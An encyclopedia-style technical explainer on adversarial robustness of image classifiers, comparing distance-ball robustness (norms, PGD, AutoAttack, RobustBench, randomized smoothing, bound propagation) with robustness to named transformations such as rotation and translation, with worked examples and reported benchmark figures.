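# Adversarial robustness within an input distance and robustness to specific transformations

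## What a claim of robustness must specify

In machine learning, a model is robust if its output stays the same when its input changes in ways that should make no difference. For example, suppose an image classifier, a program that assigns one label to a picture, correctly labels a photograph of a dog. Adding faint noise, a tiny random shift in the brightness of every pixel, leaves the photograph looking the same to a person. Rotating the photograph by ten degrees changes how it looks, but a person can still easily recognize the dog. The classifier might keep its label under the noise but not under the rotation, or the other way round, so a claim of robustness must specify which changes it covers.

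A claim of robustness must specify its perturbation set, the altered inputs for which the model must give the same answer as for the original. Researchers mostly define this set in one of two ways. Some choose a distance budget ε and include every input within that distance of the original, whatever the change looks like. This set is called a distance ball. Others choose a transformation, such as rotation, and include its output for every allowed setting, for instance every angle up to ten degrees. Robustness to this second kind of set is called transformation-specific robustness.

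### Measuring a change to an image

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label f(x). A greyscale image with n pixels is a vector of n numbers, each between 0 for black and 1 for white, so a 28 × 28 picture of a handwritten digit has 784 entries. The label f(x) can be wrong, so the true label has a separate symbol, y. The true label often comes from people who look at the picture.

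Suppose an image has only three pixels, (0.2, 0.6, 0.8), and someone alters it to (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). The difference is (0, 0.3, −0.4). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three common measures of its size:

- The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed, here 2. (Strictly it is a count and not a norm, but the name has stuck.)
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, √(0² + 0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
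- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, here 0.4.

A change that is small under one distance measure can be large under another. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, give wrong answers by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. With 256 brightness levels, that is an ℓ∞ change of about 0.004, which is too small to see, but the ℓ0 change can include every pixel in the image. Turning a single black pixel white has an ℓ0 size of 1 and the largest possible ℓ∞ size.

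All three norms compare pixels position by position, and a rotation moves the content to new positions. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) points out that people usually see little difference after a small rotation or shift, but the change can be large in these norms. For example, moving a single white pixel one place to the right on a black background gives an ℓ∞ change of 1, the largest possible when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

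### Four choices

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, give a general form that covers most claims in the field. Write B(x) for the perturbation set around x, and d_out for some measure of the gap between two outputs. The prediction at x is robust if

max d_out(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ, over all x′ in B(x).

The claim holds if the output for every altered input x′ in B(x) is within a tolerance δ of the original output. For classifiers, researchers usually set d_out to 0 when two labels agree and 1 when they differ, with δ = 0, so a single changed label in B(x) makes the claim false. Schuchardt and colleagues define B(x) as a distance ball, but the formula also works if B(x) contains x rotated by every angle from −10° to 10°.

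Anyone who uses this form has to define B(x) precisely, because details such as the choice of norm affect which changes it includes. The three-pixel change above lies inside the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.4 but outside the ℓ2 ball with the same ε. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, treats the norm and the radius as "part of the robustness specification". Some applications impose further limits. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, studied detectors of malicious PDF files that work from counts of keywords. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can hardly remove any without corrupting the file, so the study's perturbation set contained only files with extra keywords, up to a maximum number.

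The "max" in the formula is also a choice. Replacing it with an average measures how often the prediction survives when the change is drawn at random from a stated distribution, which is called probabilistic robustness. The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same kind of classifier. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered images of handwritten digits with changes computed to cause errors. These changes reduced accuracy to 0% with a standard deviation of only about 0.06 per pixel, while random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times larger, left accuracy at 51%. The worst case is the relevant figure against an attacker who can choose the change, but the average may be more useful for a camera that drifts a little from day to day, provided the assumed distribution resembles the real drift.

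Comparing outputs is simple when the output is one label, but when a model returns numbers or positions, someone has to decide how much change to tolerate, and some change may be correct. Schuchardt and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts a path from drone footage. If the drone turns, the image rotates, and the predicted path should rotate with it. A model that left the path unchanged would be wrong, yet it would get a perfect score under the formula above. They therefore rotate the new output back by the same angle before comparing it with the old one.

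A claim of robustness must also specify which label counts as correct, because the formula does not include the true label y. A classifier that answers "cat" to every input is perfectly robust by this standard. Zhao's monograph uses two conventions: its definition of an adversarial example requires f(x′) ≠ y, while its definition of the robust radius, the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction, compares f(x′) with f(x). The two agree when the model classifies x correctly. When the model is wrong, the first convention counts the unchanged image as an adversarial example, even if the wrong prediction is very stable. Carlini and Wagner note that this affects reported results, since the easiest attack on a classifier with 80% accuracy needs no change on the other 20% of images. Both conventions also assume that x′ has the same true label as x, which researchers dispute for some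 perturbation sets.

### Groups, invariance and equivariance

The drone example needs some vocabulary from algebra, which we can introduce with a 2 × 2 image. Let the top row be a, b and the bottom row c, d. A quarter turn clockwise makes the top row c, a and the bottom row d, b. The turn moves every pixel value to a new position without changing any of them.

The rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. The set includes a rotation that changes nothing (0°), any two rotations in succession equal another in the set (180° and then 270° is 450°, which is the same as 90°), and each rotation has another in the set, or itself, that undoes it (270° undoes 90°). *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) uses a larger group called p4, which combines these rotations with shifts by whole pixels on a square grid.

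Here g·x is the image x after a transformation g from the group. A model is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g and every x, so turning the image never affects the output. It is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), so the output turns with the image. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the transformation does nothing to the output. Which property is desirable depends on the task. In *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018), the networks that give one label to an image have an invariant output, and the networks that mark regions within it have an equivariant one, since the marked regions must stay aligned with the tissue.

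Neither kind of robustness is good in itself. Schuchardt and colleagues observe that ignoring rotation may suit a program that outlines cell nuclei but not one that reads digits, which could then no longer tell a 6 from a 9.

The ten-degree rotation from the opening fits this scheme less neatly than a quarter turn does. Rotations by all possible angles form a group, at least for idealised images, but rotations by at most ten degrees do not, because two in succession can make twenty degrees. On a pixel grid, a ten-degree turn also sends most pixels to positions between the grid points, so software has to interpolate and fill the empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues paint black. Turning the image back by ten degrees therefore generally does not recover the original. A claim of robustness to rotations over a limited range of angles is weaker and messier than a claim of invariance under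 a group, but it is often sufficient.

### Failed attacks and certificates

An attack is a search of the perturbation set for an x′ that refutes the claim. A failed attack doesn't prove the claim, because the search may have missed such an x′. A certificate is a proof that the prediction stays the same over the whole set.

The three-pixel image (0.2, 0.6, 0.8) shows the difference between a proof of robustness and an attack. Suppose a toy classifier answers "bright" whenever the pixels add up to more than 1.2. The original image adds up to 1.6. If no pixel may change by more than 0.1, the sum can fall only to 1.3, so the answer stays "bright" everywhere in the ball. This calculation is a certificate that covers infinitely many images. If the limit is 0.15, an attack can darken every pixel by that amount, which lowers the sum to 1.15 and flips the answer. The smallest per-pixel limit that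 allows a flip therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.15. Carlini and Wagner describe the same relation for neural networks, where a proof gives a lower bound on robustness and an attack gives an upper bound.

Suppose the tester had looked for that attack by drawing each pixel's change at random between −0.15 and 0.15. Only about one draw in 1,300 flips the answer, so a hundred draws would probably all fail, and those failures would be almost no evidence about whether the classifier is robust. On real images, which have thousands of pixels, a bad search can miss far more.

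This has happened with published defences. Defensive distillation trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's output probabilities instead of plain labels, to try to make the classifier smoother. It cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three stronger attacks, one for each of the norms above, and all three succeeded on 100% of the images tested, which showed that the defence had been weak from the start.

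Biggio and colleagues had encountered a milder version of this problem with their PDF detectors. Their attack followed the gradient, the direction in which the detector's score falls fastest, and neural networks seemed to resist it much better than support vector machines, another common classifier. This was because the networks' score was almost flat around most malicious files, so the search had no slope to follow and stopped. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, the attack evaded the networks much more often.

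A named transformation has so few parameters that an evaluator can test settings across its whole range. Engstrom and colleagues, for example, tested 31 rotation angles between −30° and 30°. This is a far more thorough search than anyone can make of a distance ball in thousands of dimensions, but it is still an attack rather than a proof, because the angles are two degrees apart and a model could fail at one in between.

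A certificate is valid only for the perturbation set in its statement, and some certificates hold only with high probability. Certificates are also often conservative, as Zhao notes, so a prediction may hold far beyond the radius that the proof covers. Neither a failed proof nor a failed attack therefore shows whether a model is robust.

### From pixel changes to geometric ones

Researchers usually trace the modern literature on pixel perturbations to December 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network give a wrong label, and found changes too faint to notice, some of which also fooled a second network trained on different data. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to treating this as the start of the field. By 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, were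 showing that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam message past a linear filter and leave it readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues also first presented their gradient attack in 2013, and showed it making a linear classifier label an altered 3 as a 7. Work on geometric transformations followed in July 2015, when Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, measured the smallest geometric transformation that changes a classifier's label. They explicitly related their score to the minimal perturbation of Szegedy and colleagues, but measured distance along a path of gradually transformed images rather than straight across pixel space. On handwritten digits, two classifiers with nearly the same test error (0.7% and 0.8%) had clearly different scores for shifts (1.7 and 2.1), where a higher score means a larger shift is needed to change the label. A convolutional network with three hidden layers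 did much worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For an image with an average score, the transformed version that fooled the network was hard to tell from the original by eye.

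## Robustness within a distance ball

Most research on adversarial examples scores a classifier by its robust error, the share of images whose distance ball contains at least one point that the classifier gets wrong. As a formula,

robust error = E [ max 1{f(x′) ≠ y}, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ].

The term 1{f(x′) ≠ y} is 1 if the classifier mislabels x′ and 0 otherwise. E is the expected value over pairs of an image x and its true label y. Researchers estimate this value by averaging over a test set. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error.

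If a classifier mislabels one of four unaltered test images, that image counts as an error at every ε. If the smallest changes that cause mistakes on the other three have sizes 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, robust accuracy is 50% at ε = 0.015 and 25% at ε = 0.03, where only one image is still labelled correctly under every allowed change. Robust accuracy can fall very steeply for real networks. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-18, a common image network, that labelled 91.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 39.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, which is one brightness level per pixel, then to 6.5% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255.

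### The premise about labels

Nobody relabels x′, so the definition assumes that every point in the ball has the same true label as the original image. It also assumes that y is the correct label for the original image, although benchmark datasets contain some mislabelled images. If the true label of some x′ differs from y, the definition counts the correct answer on x′ as an error and the answer y as correct.

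The premise that every image in the ball keeps the original's correct label must fail for large ε. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 a plain grey rectangle lies in the ball of every image in the dataset. A classifier can give that rectangle only one label, so it makes a mistake in the ball of every image from any other class. At smaller budgets, whether the premise holds depends on the images, and researchers have challenged it even at 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks of that size on one kind of classifier "not infrequently" changed what people saw in a similar way.

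### The usual budgets

| Images | Norm | Budget ε | Largest allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits, 28 × 28 | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 76 of 255 brightness levels per pixel |
| CIFAR-10, colour photographs, 32 × 32 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8 levels per colour value |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | about 2 levels per colour value if spread evenly |
| ImageNet, larger photographs in 1,000 classes | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4 levels per colour value |

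Perturbation budgets are set by convention. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), for example, uses 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Budgets for other combinations of norm and dataset are less settled. For ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet, some recent evaluations use 2 and others use 3.

The MNIST budget of 0.3 allows changes that are easy to see. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studied attacks on greyscale scans of ballot marks, found that changes became noticeable at 16/255 and easy to detect at 32/255, which is less than half the MNIST budget. But a digit drawn in pure black and white stays readable, because black pixels can rise only to 0.3 and white pixels can fall only to 0.7. Thresholding at 0.5 therefore recovers the original exactly. The premise requires only that the label stay the same, so the changes can be visible.

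People often describe the colour budgets as imperceptible, which is roughly true at 4/255 and doubtful at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people bird photographs one at a time and asked whether each had been altered. They did poorly on the smallest changes but spotted most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Volunteers in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) had more trouble with face photographs, identifying the altered picture no better than by guessing at 4/255, 61% of the time at 8/255 and 88% at 16/255. The two studies used different pictures and attacks, and both used photographs much larger than CIFAR-10's, so they are only a rough guide to how that benchmark's altered images look.

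*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares its 8/255 attacks with everyday edits using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. The attacks scored 0.067, cropping two pixels and resizing scored 0.074, and saving the image again as a nearly lossless JPEG scored 0.006.

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 are too visible for a truly successful attack, and that smaller budgets matter more wherever a human operator might notice something odd. This seems right for attacks that have to escape notice, but it applies less to fully automatic systems, where nobody looks at the inputs.

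### Searching the ball

For a large network, computing the maximum in the robust error exactly is out of reach, so evaluators search the ball for a mistake. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ ball it works like this:

1. Pick a random starting point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives the true label less probability, so the gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the model towards a mistake.
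3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project back into the ball: reset any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for any pixel below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the steps run out.

Projected gradient descent updates the input by x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign ∇L(x_t, y)), where L is the loss and Π is the projection onto the ball. Despite its name, the method is used here to maximize the loss. In an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at its original value and always moves in the same direction reaches the edge in four steps. A fifth step would move it 10/255 from its original value, so the projection returns it to 8/255. For an ℓ2 ball, the projection shrinks the whole difference x′ − x to length ε whenever it is longer.

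Because a single run can get stuck, evaluators restart from several random points and count the image as an error if any run succeeds.

Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training loop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the objective as

min over θ of Σ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum finds a damaging change δ for each training image, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the network labels the damaged image correctly. The extra searches can make training 3 to 30 times as slow. They also make a large difference: when Redgrave and Czajka trained ResNet-18 this way, its accuracy at 8/255 rose from zero to 28.4%, though its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.7% to 74.4%.

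### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

A bad choice of step size or number of steps in PGD can make a weak model look strong. In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two of them are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximizes the usual training loss, and the other maximizes a loss based on the gaps between the model's raw scores, which still gives a usable gradient when the model is extremely confident. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. The fourth, Square, randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. Square uses no gradients, so it can succeed against models whose flat gradients would stop the other three. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

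RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published models. Its maintainers started it because there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and no clear way to tell which defences worked. They restrict the kinds of model they admit, since some designs defeat standard attacks without being robust. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, each designed for one defence, especially where AutoAttack's score looks too high.

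Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled the scores of 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard. As of July 2026 the top entries were:

| Benchmark | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
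| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. All four entries use *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. Before each activation function, it replaces values near their training-set average with that average. This blocks small variations that an attack could otherwise exploit.

The rest of the progress has come largely from scale. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 by training on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. The leaderboard has no models newer than 2024 and omits some strong results. Wang and colleagues reported 71.0% on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack, nearly nine points above the leaderboard's top ImageNet entry, using a billion-parameter model and more than a billion images.

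Robust models remain less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared each robust model with a conventionally trained network of the same or a similar architecture and found average gaps of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across the four benchmarks. About half of these comparisons used only a similar architecture, but the gaps were still 4.0 to 14.0 points when the architectures matched exactly.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

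AutoAttack tests whether a change within one chosen ε causes a mistake. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes one, so running it once on each image gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every ε, as in the example with four images. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined several such attacks into ensembles. They used 17 defended models to decide how many queries (forward or backward passes through the model) to give each attack, then tested the resulting ensembles on 13 others.

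At the standard ℓ2 budgets, their largest ensemble, with 12,000 queries per image, did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models and lowered the estimate of robust accuracy by 1.5 points on average. For one ImageNet model, the estimate fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. The ℓ∞ scores on the leaderboard are therefore probably close to what current general-purpose attacks can find, while some ℓ2 scores, particularly on ImageNet, are too high. But all the attacks in these ensembles rely on gradients, so the ensembles could overestimate the robustness of a defence that hides its gradients.

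The choice of ε also affects which model looks best. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. Rankings also depend on the norm. A model trained against ℓ∞ attacks ranked first over the whole ℓ∞ curve, but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2.

### Randomized smoothing

These scores all come from attacks, whereas randomized smoothing gives a certificate. It takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g, that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common answer. This noise is part of the classifier and is separate from camera noise. Some later methods randomize a transformation's parameters, such as a rotation angle, instead of the pixels.

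Suppose f assigns label A to a fraction p_A of the noisy copies of x, with p_A above one half. These copies form a round cloud centred on x. Moving the image to x′ = x + δ shifts the cloud by δ without changing its shape. When δ is small, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the fraction labelled A can fall only slightly, even if f's output changes abruptly between nearby images.

Among all functions f that return A on a fraction p_A of the original cloud, the worst is the one whose probability of returning A falls most when the cloud moves by δ. This f returns A at the points that lose the largest share of their probability, which are the points furthest back along the direction of movement. It therefore returns A everywhere behind some flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and something else everywhere in front of that boundary.

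This reduces the problem to one dimension. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. If the boundary is a distance t ahead of x, the fraction of the cloud behind it is Φ(t/σ). Setting this equal to p_A gives t = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). After the image moves a distance r towards the boundary, the share of A answers is Φ((t − r)/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than t. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore

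R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. At a distance of 1, the worst possible f would still return A on about 63% of noisy copies. At a distance of R, this share falls to 50%, which is a tie.

The exact value of p_A is unknown, so the method uses a lower bound estimated from samples. If the network classifies all 100 noisy copies as A, then p_A is at least 0.933 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.75. If it classifies all copies as A with 1,000 copies, the radius is 1.23, and with 100,000 it is 1.91. Certifying a large radius therefore takes many runs of the network, and the certificate still has a small chance of being wrong. Raising σ increases the radius for a given p_A, but heavy noise hides detail and tends to lower p_A.

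The guarantee is naturally suited to ℓ2 distance and becomes weak when converted to ℓ∞. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is outside the radius of 1.16. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a guarantee with that radius covers an ℓ∞ change of less than one brightness level.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts with the range of values that each pixel can take in the ball and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each unit in the network can take. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, this proves that no point in the ball can change the prediction.

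A toy network takes two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, and gives class A the score x₁ + x₂ and class B the score x₂ + 0.4. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, A's score lies between 1.0 and 1.2 and B's between 0.85 and 0.95. A's lowest score is above B's highest, which proves robustness. With a budget of 0.1, A's score lies between 0.9 and 1.3 and B's between 0.8 and 1.0. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails, but the prediction is still robust because A leads by x₁ − 0.4, which is at least 0.1. The ranges overlap because they were computed separately, which allowed x₂ to be low in one score and high in the other. In a deep network, this error builds up from layer to layer. Tighter methods track how units depend on one another or split the ball into smaller cases, and both take more computation.

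A proof of this kind holds with certainty, applies to the network itself instead of a voting version of it, and handles ℓ∞ balls directly. But it needs access to every weight, whereas smoothing only needs to run the network and so can handle much larger ones. Proofs also work best on small networks trained to have tight bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for instance, still uses a seven-layer network, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It reports certified accuracy, the share of images for which a verifier completes a proof, alongside accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under AutoAttack, and true robust accuracy lies between them.

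### Why researchers use distance balls

Distance balls are attractive mainly because they are simple. A norm and a number define the perturbation set, and anyone can check whether an altered image is in it by subtracting the original and measuring the difference. Projecting onto the ball also takes little compute, which makes gradient attacks and adversarial training practical. Researchers who use the same ε on the same test images can compare their results directly. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so a proof of robustness at 8/255 also holds at 4/255.

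Defining robustness with a distance ball also doesn't require a list of transformations. A defender who prepares for rotation, blur and fog may have missed other transformations, whereas the ball includes every change up to a chosen size, most of which don't correspond to any named transformation.

Hardly anyone claims that real attackers stay within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. RobustBench defends this definition of robustness mainly by citing other benefits of models trained to meet it. It cites research on transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task), more interpretable decisions, security, and robustness to perturbations not used in training.

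The evidence on that last benefit is mixed, even among pixel norms. Wang and colleagues trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, yet beat the previous best ℓ2 and ℓ1 results for models trained this way on ImageNet by about 14 and 13 points. Three of the ImageNet models that Scionis and colleagues tested ranked near the top under all four norms, which gives this some support. But on CIFAR-10, their best ℓ∞ model was in the bottom half under every other norm.

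## Robustness to a named transformation

A small rotation can take an image far outside the usual distance balls, so to cover rotations researchers name the transformation and state which settings they allow. Let ψ_θ(x) be the image x after a transformation with setting θ, such as a rotation by θ degrees, and let Θ be the allowed range, such as −30° to 30°. The prediction at x is robust to the transformation if

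f(ψ_θ(x)) = f(x) for every θ in Θ.

The perturbation set contains one altered image for each θ. Rotating an image from −30° to 30° traces a curve through the space of all possible images, and the robustness claim covers only the images on that curve. A 28 × 28 image can change in 784 independent directions, but rotation moves it only back and forth along the curve.

Evaluators usually count an input x as correct only if f(ψ_θ(x)) = y for every θ they try, assuming that none of these transformations changes the true label.

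### Rotation and translation as a formula

Engstrom and colleagues combine a rotation with a shift, so θ stands for three numbers: an angle φ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With the centre of the image at (0, 0), whatever is at position (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos φ − v sin φ + δu

v′ = u sin φ + v cos φ + δv.

For example, a rotation by 30° followed by a shift of (2, −1) moves the content at (10, 0) to (10.66, 4).

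There is no pixel at 10.66, so for each pixel of the new image, the software finds the point in the original that lands there. It then uses bilinear interpolation, which averages the four pixels around that point and gives nearer ones more weight. If the point lies a quarter of the way from a pixel of brightness 0.2 to its neighbour of brightness 0.6 in the same row, the new pixel gets 0.3. Where the point falls outside the original picture, Engstrom and colleagues usually use black but also tried a mirror image of the picture's edge.

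### Searching three parameters

Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways to find a combination of angle and shifts that causes a mistake.

Grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced values. "Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness" used five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 rotation angles, which gives 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 altered copies of each image. A similar grid over all images within a set distance of the original is impossible, because even with two values per pixel, a 28 × 28 image would need 2^784 copies, or about 10^236.

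Worst-of-k sampling draws k random settings of the transformation and keeps the one with the highest loss. If a fraction q of the allowed settings fool the model, the probability that at least one of the k draws fools it is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Ten draws find a mistake 89% of the time when 20% of the settings cause one, but 10% of the time when 1% do.

Gradient ascent adapts the usual pixel attack. Bilinear interpolation lets the evaluator compute how the loss changes with φ, δu and δv, so the search can start from random values and repeatedly adjust all three in the direction that raises the loss. This method needs access to the network's internals, whereas the other two need only its outputs.

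The experiments allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of about 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. The networks were typical of the late 2010s, including a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives their accuracy after standard training.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
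| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 transformations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The grid cut accuracy from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Much of the drop came from combining shifts with rotations. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66% under the worst shift alone and 25% under the worst rotation alone, so testing them separately would have made the network look much more robust than it was.

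Rotating or shifting an image can push part of it out of the frame, which might explain the errors. To check, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with a wide black border, so no content was lost. The grid still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

### Why gradient ascent fails here

On CIFAR-10, using gradient ascent to find the worst rotation and shift for each image left accuracy at 63%, while grid search reduced it to 3%. The 200 steps of gradient ascent lowered accuracy no more than one random transformation did. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images and found many low peaks, along with large flat areas on MNIST. Gradient ascent stops at the nearest peak, and it makes no progress in flat areas because there is no gradient to follow.

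Suppose the loss for some image has a peak of 0.5 at 8° and a peak of 3 at −22°. A search that starts at 5° climbs to 8° and stays there, because it would have to pass through angles with lower loss to reach −22°. At 8°, the network gives the true label a probability of e^−0.5, or about 61%, so its answer is still correct. At −22° that probability is only 5%, so with ten classes some other label must have a higher probability, and the network's answer is wrong.

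The loss over pixels has many peaks too, but earlier experiments found that they have similar heights, so it matters little which one the search reaches. *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, an early version of the work by Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues, conjectures that the search over rotations and translations is harder because it has so few dimensions. This seems plausible, since a search in three dimensions has fewer ways around a dip than one in thousands.

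The angles that fool a network often don't form one continuous range. The network may mislabel an image at some angles, label it correctly at larger ones, and mislabel it again at still larger ones, so testing only the two extreme angles is not enough.

The early version searched a finer grid of 100 angles and every whole-pixel shift, or 4,900 transformations per image. This search reduced a standard MNIST network's accuracy to 0.01%, while gradient ascent reduced it to 64%. The finer grid probably explains only part of the difference from the later version's 26%, because the early version also used a different network, which was less accurate on random transformations (82% against 94%).

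### Augmentation, worst-of-10 training and voting

The simplest defence is data augmentation, which applies a random rotation and shift to each training image. Worst-of-10 training draws ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. It takes about six times as long as standard training. Voting leaves training unchanged. The network classifies several copies of the input, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the most common label.

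The next table shows accuracy under the same grid attack. Engstrom and colleagues trained each defended network twice, once on the attack's range and once on a slightly wider one, and the table gives the better result.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Voting only | 18.8% | 7.9% | 40.2% |
| Augmentation | 97.0% | 61.7% | 33.9% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.9% | 71.2% | 52.8% |
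| Worst-of-10 training and voting | 98.5% | 81.5% | 56.5% |

Augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST, but on ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy by less than three points and mainly improved the average case. An ImageNet network trained on transformations from the attack's range correctly labelled 69% of randomly transformed images, but only 33% when each image was given the worst transformation on the grid. This training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76% to 66%, a loss that worst-of-10 training avoided.

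Voting alone made the standard MNIST network worse, possibly because the copies can be rotated further than the attack allows. If the attack turns a digit by 30°, some copies will be rotated by up to 45°, and a network trained only on upright digits may do badly on them.

The rule for filling the border also affects robustness. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with augmentation and black borders kept 60% accuracy against a grid attack that also used black borders, but only 41% when the attack used mirrored ones. Training on both kinds gave 57% against black borders and 53% against mirrored ones. The first network had therefore learned to handle rotations drawn with black borders, so a robustness claim has to include the filling rule in its definition of ψ.

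### Twenty-four transformations

*Beyond Lp Norms* (Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, 2021) extended the worst-of-k test to 24 transformations in five groups: geometric changes, random noise, blur, photometric changes (brightness and contrast) and weather such as fog or snow. Gradient attacks again had little success because the loss was just as uneven for many of the new transformations, so the tests used the worst of 50 random settings.

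A ResNet-50 trained without augmentation labelled 68.4% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. Under attack, its accuracy averaged 21.4% over the 24 transformations. Accuracy fell to 0.1% under one kind of coarse noise, so at most 0.1% of the images could have been labelled correctly under all 24 attacks. The true worst-case accuracy under noise may be even lower than measured. Gaussian noise has one strength setting but also draws a new random value for every pixel, so 50 draws cover a tiny part of what it can produce.

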